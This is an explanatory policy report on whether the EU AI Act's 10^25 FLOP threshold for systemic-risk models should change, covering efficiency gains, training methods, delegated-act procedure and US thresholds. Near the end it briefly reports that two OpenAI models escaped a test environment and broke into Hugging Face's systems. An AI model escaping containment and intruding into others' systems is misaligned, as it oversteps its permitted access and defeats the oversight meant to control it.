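C(t) = 10^25 / 6^t

After three years, it is 10^25 / 216, or about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The table compares this with a threshold that grows fivefold a year to keep up with the largest runs.

| Years since the threshold was set | Threshold that follows the largest runs | Threshold that follows a fixed capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
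| 3 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

The two thresholds are now about 27,000 times apart, so no compromise between them would come close to serving both purposes.

If efficiency has improved sixfold a year, a model as capable as one that took 10^25 FLOP to train in 2023 could now take less than 10^23, the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model. Its provider might then have none of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, let alone the stricter ones.

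There are good reasons to doubt that figure. 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with one billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens, by the 6 × P × D formula. Such a small model is unlikely to match GPT-4 on everything, if only because it has far less room to store facts.

Small models do much better on narrow tasks than on broad ones. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used only about 2% of the compute of its original training. But they add that small models seem less flexible than larger ones across different subjects. An average efficiency gain therefore probably overstates how much less compute is needed for broad ability and understates the reduction for some specialised skills.

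Even so, the compute needed to reach a given capability has almost certainly fallen. If efficiency had improved only threefold a year, the same capability would take 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP today, a twenty-seventh of the EU threshold. That would make 10^25 badly out of date as a marker for a fixed level of capability.

The problem is more serious for abilities that appeared after 2023, since few people now worry much about what that year's best models could do. Suppose a model in 2026 is the first that can give real help with a biological attack, and that it took 10^26 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold a year, other developers could match it with less than 10^25 FLOP about fifteen months later, and the presumption would not apply to their models.

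### Frontier models below 10^26

The argument for raising the threshold assumes that the most advanced models are also among those trained with the most compute. Anthropic gave a reason to doubt this in December 2026. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which included figures on Claude that AI companies rarely share. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records.

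This is far less than the growth of the largest runs would suggest. If the largest run had started at the size of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's and grown fourfold a year for three years, it would have reached 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, or 6.3 × 10^27 at fivefold. Some of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 therefore used less than a thirtieth of the compute expected from the trend.

The trend may still be accurate for the largest runs. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, and its biggest could well be above 10^26. Growth in training runs may also have slowed for a while. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people were disappointed by GPT-4.5, a very large model from February 2025, and that AI companies were reportedly already getting poor returns from size alone. But it also argues that the race to build bigger models isn't over.

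Kaplan attributes Anthropic's savings to algorithmic progress. 机器之心 reports that he even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, which is consistent because companies also use compute for experiments. A company might use 10^27 FLOP on trial runs to find a method that produces an excellent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would count only the 5 × 10^25.

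#### What a rise to 10^26 would exempt

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 in 2025, before Anthropic's disclosure. Of the 33 models on Epoch's list, 25 have a numerical estimate, and 23 of those are below 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 405B, the Aramco and Mistral models, or even GPT-4.5. If the aim is to identify the leading models, most of these don't need to be covered.

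Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would stay in the tier. Epoch calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It may well be too high, because Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that outsiders generally overestimate the compute Anthropic's models need.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 could also exempt most of the Claude models from 2026 from the stricter duties, including some that were the most advanced available when they came out. Grok-3, by then well over a year old, would still be covered. The threshold was meant to identify the most advanced models, but it would then cover an older, weaker model while exempting newer, stronger ones.

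McCandlish also argued that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, he said relying on this figure had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulation. Anthropic has an interest in how regulators set thresholds, but McCandlish said a lower figure would probably affect it more than most of its rivals, which makes his argument harder to dismiss as self-serving.

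McCandlish's comments also suggest that the current EU threshold still covers many of these models. He said that starting American rules for large developers at 10^25, as Anthropic favors, would probably bring more Claude models into scope, which makes sense only if a fair number of them are between 10^25 and 10^26.

#### Is Anthropic counting the way the EU does?

A figure "under 10^26" is hard to interpret without knowing what it includes. A company could count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic's figure apparently also includes later training, including reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified this on social media. The EU total includes later training too.

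It is less clear whether Anthropic included the compute used to generate synthetic training data, as the EU count does. If Anthropic left it out, a model that it puts at 8 × 10^25 FLOP would reach 10^26 by the EU's count if generating synthetic data took another 2 × 10^25. Some Claude models might then stay above a raised threshold. The difference matters less at 10^25, because a model already above that threshold stays above it when more compute is counted.

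Anthropic also gave no figures for individual models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that the Fable and Mythos models used more than 10^26 FLOP and that several versions of the smaller Claude Opus used less. If he is right, a 10^26 threshold would still cover Anthropic's strongest releases. But it would leave out some models that advanced the frontier, since Anthropic's statement explicitly includes such models.

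### Why compute predicts less than it used to

When the negotiators chose 10^25, pre-training accounted for almost all of a model's training compute and most of its ability. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on example answers, the stage after pre-training, took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. A regulator who knew the size of the pre-training run therefore knew most of what could be inferred from compute. Three newer practices have made pre-training compute a weaker guide to a model's ability.

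#### Reinforcement learning

Companies created reasoning models through reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, a grader or an automatic check scores its answers, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful approaches more likely. This works especially well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result.

Kaplan's figures show how much this stage can add. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so a lower loss means a better base model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's models show the same pattern:

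| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, and by Epoch's estimates it took more compute to train than GPT-4o. It still scored 12 points lower than o3, a reasoning model that probably had a weaker base model.

This is strong evidence against judging a model by pre-training compute alone, but weaker evidence against the EU threshold, which also counts reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published how much compute it used for o3's reinforcement learning. If it used an enormous amount, o3's total could exceed GPT-4.5's, and ranking the two models by compute would again give the right order.

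The one case with useful public figures suggests a smaller amount. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after the main run, and that the improvement was disproportionately large for the compute used. If another developer used 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and followed the same split, the total would be 1.06 × 10^25, which would put the finished model just above the threshold. But that total is only a quarter higher than the compute for pre-training, and a regulator could learn little from it about how much more capable the model had become.

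Overall progress sped up at about the time companies turned to these methods. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. This is consistent with reinforcement learning making each unit of compute more productive, but companies were changing many other things at the same time.

#### Synthetic data

Developers increasingly train models on material that other models, or the same model, wrote. The simple formula 6 × P × D covers only the compute a model uses to learn from each token. When a model writes its own training material, writing it can take far more compute than learning from it.

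AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's system for playing the board game Go, is an extreme example. It learned by playing against itself. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10^11. More than 99% of the compute therefore went into producing the examples, and a count that left out that compute would be too low by a factor of about 540.

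The EU rules avoid that mistake in principle, but they create a different problem. Two developers could train identical models on data of equal quality, and one could have a much higher official total because it wasted compute generating its training data. The higher total would not help the regulator judge what the model can do.

#### Computation at the time of use

The EU threshold does not count the compute used to run a finished model. This mattered little when models answered immediately, but many models can now reason for a long time, try a problem repeatedly and choose the best attempt.

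Producing one token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes 10^14 FLOP. If the model makes 100 separate attempts, each with 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the same question takes 10^18 FLOP, ten thousand times as much. The model may then solve problems it would otherwise fail, but its training compute hasn't changed.

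In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly, but perhaps only 10^24 in one that reasons at length and makes many attempts. The first model's training compute would be ten times the EU threshold, and the second's a tenth of it. The figures are illustrative, and the amount of training compute that extra reasoning and attempts can replace surely differs from task to task. Extra attempts help most when somebody can recognise a correct answer, and they help little with a fact that the model never learned.

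Adding this compute to the total wouldn't solve the problem. A developer can't know before release how much compute customers will use per answer, and a mediocre model with many users would build up a huge total. Ansari also points out that software around a model can make it more capable by giving it tools and a lasting memory, which may add little compute of any kind.

### Does a first filter have to be accurate?

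Supporters of the threshold accept most of this but reply that it only has to work as a first filter. Erben and colleagues write that it "does not need to be perfect" because the Commission can designate models it misses. Ansari, who is more critical, also calls compute thresholds a useful first screen for models that might be highly capable.

Reinforcement learning and long reasoning work best on a model that is already good, and a good base model still takes a lot of pre-training. Companies have also tended to use efficiency gains to build better models instead of cheaper ones. While both remain true, few developers will reach the frontier with a very small training run, so a threshold well below the largest runs will cover most frontier developers.

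By that standard, 10^25 still does reasonably well. No public evidence shows that a leading general-purpose model of 2026 was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic's comments suggest that even unusually efficient ones often took more. The threshold misses few leading models because it is now far below the largest training runs. Keeping it fixed has helped here, since a threshold that had risen fivefold a year since 2023 would now be above 10^27 and would leave out most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

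The disadvantage is that the threshold also covers a growing number of older and weaker models. Their providers must meet the full set of duties unless they can rebut the presumption, which is hard. One more ageing model is probably a modest burden for OpenAI or Google, which already have the staff and procedures. A smaller developer whose only large model is just above 10^25 may have to put the same staff and procedures in place for a model that is years behind the leaders. Regulators may also spend some of their limited time on models that no longer need special attention.

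Developers can also design models to stay below any fixed threshold, and they have more reason to do so when the duties above it are expensive. This makes the threshold a less reliable filter, and counting the models above it won't reveal the problem.

The defence is much weaker if the threshold is meant to catch a fixed level of danger. The presumption will apply to a shrinking share of new models with a given ability, and designation may not make up for this, because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises with the leading models. A 2028 model as capable as the best of 2026 might take less than 10^25 FLOP to train and be too far behind the new leaders to count as having high-impact capabilities. The Commission could still try to designate it for its impact, but might have to wait until many people were using it.

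## How can the EU change the number, and what has it done so far?

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without a new law from Parliament and the national governments. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to do so "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. By early December 2026 the Commission had not used this power, although experts and governments had pressed for a revision for more than a year.

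### The power to amend

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold and also supplement the benchmarks and indicators that count as evidence of high-impact capabilities, so it could in principle add a test score as a second trigger. The provision gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of progress that may call for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes larger training runs affordable. The legislators left the Commission to decide whether to raise or lower it.

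The Commission can change the number by adopting a delegated act. The EU treaties let legislators give the Commission the power to amend non-essential parts of a law while keeping a veto for themselves. Parliament can veto a delegated act by a majority of all its members (361 of 720), and the Council can do so by a qualified majority of governments, so France and Germany could not block a new threshold on their own. Neither institution can amend the act, so a government that preferred 3 × 10^25 could not substitute that figure in an act that set 10^26. Changing the compute threshold is therefore much easier than changing the EU's 3% deficit limit, which requires unanimity.

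Article 97 sets the conditions for the Commission's power to change the threshold. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, rewrote parts of that article in July 2026 but kept these conditions. The Commission has the power for five years from 1 August 2024. The power then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal at least three months before the first period ends. Either institution can also revoke the power at any time. Revocation would leave earlier delegated acts in force, so if it happened now, 10^25 would stay until legislators passed an ordinary amendment.

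Article 112 sets the dates for reviewing the Act, but none is specific to the threshold. The Commission must review the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. It must also report on several other subjects, including the powers of the AI Office, by August 2028, and review the whole Act by August 2029. Its first fixed deadline to account for its power over the threshold is around the start of November 2028, when a report on its delegated powers is due, nine months before their five-year term ends. That is almost five years after negotiators agreed on 10^25.

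### From draft to law

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by the member states. It normally also posts a draft online for four weeks of public comment. After the Commission adopts the final version, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. The act can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission they will not object.

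The periods for objections in this table come from the Act. The other rows are estimates, and fairly optimistic ones.

| Stage | Both institutions waive early | Nobody objects or asks for more time | One institution extends the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comments and meetings with national experts | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Revision, translation and adoption | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
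| Scrutiny by Parliament and Council | 4 weeks | 13 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Publication and entry into force | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Total | 14 weeks | 23 weeks | 36 weeks |
| Growth of the largest training runs in that time, at fivefold a year | 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 times |

The fastest route requires Parliament to vote within a month to waive its right to object, which is plausible only if hardly anyone disputes the change. The shortest realistic time is therefore a little over five months from a published draft. If the Commission published one in the first week of January 2027, the new threshold could be in force by mid-June. Writing the draft would take extra time, though less than usual because the Commission already has a study to work from.

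The largest training runs could double in size during those five months. A threshold that was right when officials drafted it would then be out of date by the time it took effect, as happened with the American limits on computer exports. The Commission could allow for this by choosing a number suited to the date it expects the threshold to take effect, but it would have to forecast growth.

### Could a court make the Commission act?

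"Shall" normally expresses a duty in EU law, but how strong a duty depends on the words around it. Under one provision added by the EU's 2026 amendments, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts on overlaps with product safety law by 2 August 2027, so it must act by that date. Under another, the Commission "is empowered" to update a list of codes used for the bodies that certify AI systems, so it may choose not to. Article 51(3) uses "shall", but it sets no deadline and applies only "when necessary".

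The European Commission accepts the duty in principle. In its FAQ on general-purpose models, it says that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary" to account for technological developments. The main questions in a lawsuit would therefore be whether a revision has become necessary and how much freedom the Commission has in deciding that.

A challenger can bring an action for failure to act under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The challenger must first formally call on the Commission to act. If the Commission has not defined its position within two months, the challenger has another two months to sue. Member states and other EU institutions can sue without showing that they have anything at stake. A company would generally have to show that the missing act concerns it directly and individually, which is difficult when the number applies to everyone.

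Sweden won a case of this kind over hormone-disrupting chemicals. An EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poison, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts setting scientific criteria for these chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date and argued that it first had to assess the economic impact. Sweden sued in July 2014, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken a clear, precise and unconditional duty. The Commission still did not adopt the criteria for biocides until September 2017.

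Anyone suing over the compute threshold would have a weaker case, because Article 51(3) sets no date and its duty is conditional. The Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in 1985, when Parliament sued the Council over transport policy. It enforced a specific obligation to open the market for transport services, which had a deadline, but not the broader instruction to create a common transport policy, because that left the Council too much choice.

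EU courts also tend to accept the Commission's judgement on complex technical questions unless it has made a manifest error. A challenger could point out that the law presumes every model above the threshold matches the most advanced ones, although the threshold now covers models far behind them. The Commission could reply that the threshold still catches nearly all the leading models and that the Act provides other ways to correct mistakes. Judges would probably hesitate to reject that answer, particularly when critics disagree about whether to raise or lower the number.

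The challenger's best argument might be that the Commission had failed to decide at all. A court can rule that an institution has unlawfully stayed silent without saying what it should have decided. But the Commission could probably defeat such a case by sending a letter explaining why 10^25 was still appropriate, and the challenger would then have to attack those reasons. Court action is therefore more likely to produce an explanation than a new number. It would also be slow, since Sweden's case took seventeen months from filing to judgment.

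### The attempts at revision

The first public push to change the number came from experts the European Commission had appointed. In July 2025, the Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models. The people who had led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk, added a statement saying they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the chapter. They thought 10^25 might have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but could soon stop singling out the most advanced ones, since some estimates suggested that hundreds of models would be above it within a few years.

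They suggested four remedies without proposing a number. The Commission could update the threshold, give providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, explore thresholds based on something other than compute, or publish enforcement priorities limiting the duties to risks specific to frontier models. The last would be the quickest because it would require no delegated act. But it would leave the old number in the law, and a company with an older model would be relying on the Commission to keep to those priorities.

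The drafters had assumed that the threshold would cover 5 to 15 providers, but they complained about the number of models it covered. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above the threshold in mid-2025 came from only twelve developers, which is within that range. The number of models affects some of the compliance work more than the rest, because companies draw up one overall safety framework but have to assess each model. When the drafters complained about the threshold, it still covered roughly as many companies as they had expected.

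#### Plans and advice in 2025

The governments' position became public on 30 July, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher number to ease the burden on local companies. According to the article, the Commission would brief member states on its plans to update the threshold at the 18 September meeting of the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the Act. The experts who supported a revision included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had helped to lead the work on the code. He also wanted a mechanism for rebuttal.

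Governments and experts could agree on a revision for different reasons. France and Germany wanted to lower costs for their own companies, and raising the threshold to 10^26 would put both Mistral models on Epoch's list below it. The experts behind the code wanted regulators to concentrate on the models that mattered most. These aims lead to the same policy only while the models below the new threshold are also less dangerous. If that changed, a government trying to protect a local company would have no reason to want a lower threshold.

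Bertuzzi reported that the Commission preferred not to tie the revision to its wider plans to simplify EU digital law. This made tactical sense because the Commission can change the number by itself, whereas putting Article 51 into a bill would have let Parliament and the Council renegotiate the whole stricter tier.

Erben and colleagues gave the most detailed advice, recommending that the EU raise the threshold to 10^26. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, published their study and five others on 10 October 2025, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' newsletter *AI View* (2025). The centre had run the pool of fifteen outside experts behind these studies from September 2024 to June 2025, working closely with the AI Office. The Commission had therefore probably seen, or at least heard of, the recommendation when it was planning to brief governments that summer.

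Erben and colleagues argued that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including some from earlier generations that probably posed no systemic risk. At 10^26, the AI Office could thoroughly evaluate a manageable number of models. They preferred 10^26 because they wanted the threshold to single out the leading models. They also wrote that it was not immediately clear where the line should be, and that 10^25 might be reasonable if the EU wanted to cover a broader group.

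They listed one pressure that pulls the number down, algorithmic efficiency, and two that may push it up. The regulator has limited staff and can assess only so many models. Society also adapts to AI, for example when newer models help defend against what older ones can do. That adaptation is much harder to measure, and nobody has proposed a way to convert it into FLOP.

Erben and colleagues acknowledged that such advice goes out of date quickly, and said they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. The Commission had paid for the study and published it but had not promised to follow its advice, and the study carries a disclaimer that it represents its authors' opinions and not the Commission's position.

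#### Priorities and an omnibus in 2026

In February 2026 an internal Commission document on that year's work leaked. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the priorities included procedural rules for general-purpose models, the AI Office's market surveillance role, and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test AI under supervision. The Commission had de-prioritised the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk, among other items.

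The delay applies to the criteria for designation, which are separate from the compute threshold. The criteria are in Annex XIII, and the Commission can update them under Article 52(4). The headline of LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), a legal news summary based on the same leak, listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. This is only a second-hand account of an internal list, but it suggests that in February the Commission was planning to review the number while putting off work on the criteria. A review could leave the number unchanged.

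LexisNexis added that it was uncertain whether de-prioritised items could still go ahead in 2026, and that the Commission can choose its own timing where a law sets none. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, and an overloaded office will usually do a task with a legal deadline before one that is due "when necessary".

Bertuzzi reported that by 9 April the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had urged one. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The Commission's rules for these models were due to become enforceable in August, so companies were preparing for inspections without knowing how long the current number would last.

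The amending law of July 2026 was the next opportunity to change the threshold. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, according to *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The final version, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, and reduced paperwork for smaller companies.

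The new law did not change Article 51 or Article 112. It amended the provisions on codes of practice in Articles 50 and 56, and rewrote three paragraphs of Article 97 to add new delegated powers. Two of the new powers have a five-year term starting in July 2026. The power to change the compute threshold kept its original start date of August 2024, its objection period and its revocation rules.

This is only weak evidence that legislators were satisfied with 10^25, because they knew that the Commission could change the number without them, and the Commission had wanted to keep the question out of the simplification package. But the omnibus shows that procedure was not the main obstacle. The EU took 250 days, or about 36 weeks, to get a law with 43 sets of changes to the AI Act from proposal to entry into force. The slowest route in the table for changing a single number takes the same time.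 If the Commission had published a draft delegated act on the day the experts' study came out, the ordinary route would have put a new threshold in force in March 2026.

#### Since enforcement began

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those in the systemic-risk tier, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative before August.

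There was no matching progress on the number. The European Parliament's research service updated its timeline of the Act on 21 October without recording any change to the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises two official meetings in Brussels in mid-November, and neither summary mentions a plan to revise the threshold. On 16 November, the AI Office briefed the Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, on enforcement and on recent developments in AI, including capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research. Two days later, the AI Board heard a similar update on AI developments. The leaders of the scientific panel took part in both meetings. The Board expects to meet next in early March 2027.

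Outside groups also focused on enforcement. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use the Commission's full powers, up to fines and removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify the compute use that companies declare. This may be a more urgent problem than where exactly the threshold is set, because a regulator that cannot check the declared totals has to trust companies about whether they are above any threshold.

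The European Commission has to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which would make it easier for outsiders to judge the threshold. By early December, the list did not seem to be on its website.

### Why has the number not moved?

Lack of staff is the simplest explanation. When the enforcement powers took effect, the unit responsible for using them had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the code had backed a call for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 working on the Act as a whole. They had also found that following the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office, because its staff were constantly meeting urgent deadlines. The EU's amending law now says that the AI Office shall have adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure",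 so the money still has to come from the normal budget negotiations.

A shortage of staff might delay a revision, but it is a weak reason to keep 10^25, because raising the threshold would reduce the number of models the same people have to supervise. With 36 staff and the 33 models that Epoch counted in mid-2025, there would be about one person per model, and some of those staff presumably have other work. The AI Office can also reduce its workload somewhat by supervising older models less closely, which requires no delegated act and attracts no criticism. A small team might reasonably prefer that, even though the providers of those models would still legally have the full duties.

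Bertuzzi pointed to the tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable. A new threshold could change a model's legal status while its developer is still training it. This is a good argument against suddenly lowering the threshold, which would impose duties on companies that had no reason to prepare. It is a much weaker argument against raising it, since a company can usually cope with having fewer duties than it expected. The rules are also unpredictable if the Commission stays silent, because companies have known since July 2025 that it was considering a change, but not when it might happen or how large it might be.

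The Commission may also think that it can correct the threshold's mistakes one model at a time, through rebuttal and designation. But the experts behind the code were asking for a rapid way to contest the presumption in the same month that the Commission set a demanding standard of proof. In early 2026 the Commission postponed its work on the criteria for designation. It can still designate models under the existing criteria, but the delay suggests that it was not strengthening designation so that it would not need to revise the threshold.

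#### Doubt about the right number

The best justification for waiting is that nobody knew which number would be better. For the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts rated how far they agreed with each of 98 statements between August and October 2024. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, and that more than one group should have a say in setting them. They disagreed about what role training compute should play, how to set the thresholds and how many there should be. Developments since the survey, especially reasoning models, have made the question harder.

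The main alternative, a threshold of 10^26, also looks worse in hindsight. If the Commission had adopted it early in 2026, some of that year's most advanced Claude models might have been released from the stricter duties. This became clear only in December, when Anthropic disclosed its compute figures. Whether or not the Commission had this risk in mind, its delay avoided what could have been an embarrassing mistake.

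The Commission may have known more than the outsiders who think it has ignored obvious evidence, because providers have to report their compute totals to it. If several of the year's leading models used, say, 6 × 10^25 FLOP, officials would have had a strong reason not to raise the threshold to 10^26, and trade secrecy would have made the figures hard to publish. This is speculation, since the Commission has given no such explanation.

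Doubt about the number is a reason to postpone a change, and that doubt should shrink as the Commission learns more. But whether the threshold should follow the leading models or a fixed level of capability is a policy choice that more data can't settle. The Commission could delay indefinitely if it waits for a scientific answer before making that choice.

#### Is it entrenchment?

A rule is entrenched when it has become hard to change for reasons other than its merits. The cash-reporting threshold in the United States is at least partly entrenched, because the police rely on the extra reports and defend the old figure. The EU threshold has no comparable defender in the record so far. The governments and experts who spoke up in 2025 wanted a revision, and none of them argued for keeping 10^25 because people had got used to it.

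But the politics may be changing. In July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, Stan reported. By November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A delegated act that released dozens of models from the stricter duties would now look to many people like badly timed deregulation, even if the models were all old and harmless. The threshold is therefore becoming politically harder to change for reasons unrelated to whether 10^25 is the right number, which is an early form of entrenchment.

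Staff shortages and real doubt seem enough to explain the delay up to the summer of 2026, so it would be unfair to blame much of it on entrenchment. The lack of a public explanation is harder to excuse. The Commission could have announced that it had reviewed the threshold, was keeping it for now, and would review it again on a certain date. This would have required no vote in Parliament and very few staff, and it would have let companies and critics see whether the Commission was keeping 10^25 on purpose.

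## Has the number taken hold outside Article 51?

The figure 10^25 appears only once in the AI Act, in Article 51(2). The other provisions on the stricter tier refer to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and give no amount of compute. A new threshold would therefore change which models those provisions cover without any redrafting. French lawmakers, by contrast, wrote the number 50 into many employment laws, which made it hard to change.

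A number can also take hold through official guidance, other governments' laws and the plans of the companies it affects. So far there is little evidence of this for 10^25 but considerable evidence for the American figure of 10^26.

### Two related numbers in the EU

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 contain two more compute criteria. The first is a rough minimum of 10^23 FLOP for a general-purpose model. Under the second, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, though the company's duties then cover only what it changed.

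Suppose a company trains a language model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

This is above 10^23 FLOP, so the model is general-purpose and the company is its provider. A software firm then trains the model further on 20 billion tokens of court judgments, which takes about 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP. The firm would become a provider itself only if it used more than a third of the original compute, which is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. It has used less than 1% of that, and would have to train the model on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to exceed it.

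Neither criterion would normally change if the Commission revised the 10^25 threshold. The Commission chose 10^23 as roughly the compute for a model with one billion parameters and a large amount of training data, because the Act's preamble treats models of at least that size as general. The match is loose, since a model that small would need almost 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. But the 10^23 criterion has nothing to do with the most advanced models. The one-third rule is a ratio, so it depends on the original model rather than on any threshold.

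The one exception is when a modifier doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it. The guidelines then substitute a third of the relevant threshold. For a systemic-risk model, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would raise this figure tenfold. The exception probably matters little, because few companies spend millions of dollars modifying a model whose compute they can't estimate.

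Raising the threshold would also affect companies that modify existing models. Under the current threshold, a company that heavily retrained Llama 3.1 405B could become the provider of a systemic-risk model. If the threshold rose to 10^26, Llama would leave that tier, and the company would probably have only the ordinary duties.

The 10^23 criterion began as a proposed 10^22 in the working paper the Commission released for consultation in April 2025, and the Commission raised it tenfold in the final version less than three months later. The law firm Orrick, which compares the two versions in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), expects the guidelines to keep evolving with the technology. The final text includes eight example models that took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't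 sign code of practice*. All eight are above the threshold first proposed, but at least one is below the final one.

That change was tenfold, like the one from 10^25 to 10^26 that people have debated since 2025. It was much easier to make because nobody yet relied on the figure and the guidelines are not binding.

### How 10^26 survived in the United States

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the figure was 10^23. Both figures were to apply until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions.

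The department never finished that work. In September 2024 it proposed a reporting rule that kept 10^26, and in January 2025 it used the same figure in an export rule covering the weights of advanced models. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and his administration announced in May that it would rescind the export rule. After that, no federal requirement based on 10^26 remained in use.

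By that time, California had also tried to use it. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. In the version described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state office would have set the compute figure from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. One of his objections was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

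Newsom convened an expert working group, which published its final report in June 2025. A California Legislature analysis describes the next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations with a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Despite the earlier veto, the definition of a frontier model still starts at 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains.

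SB 53's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to meet opponents' concerns, and for the same reason removed the state attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer.

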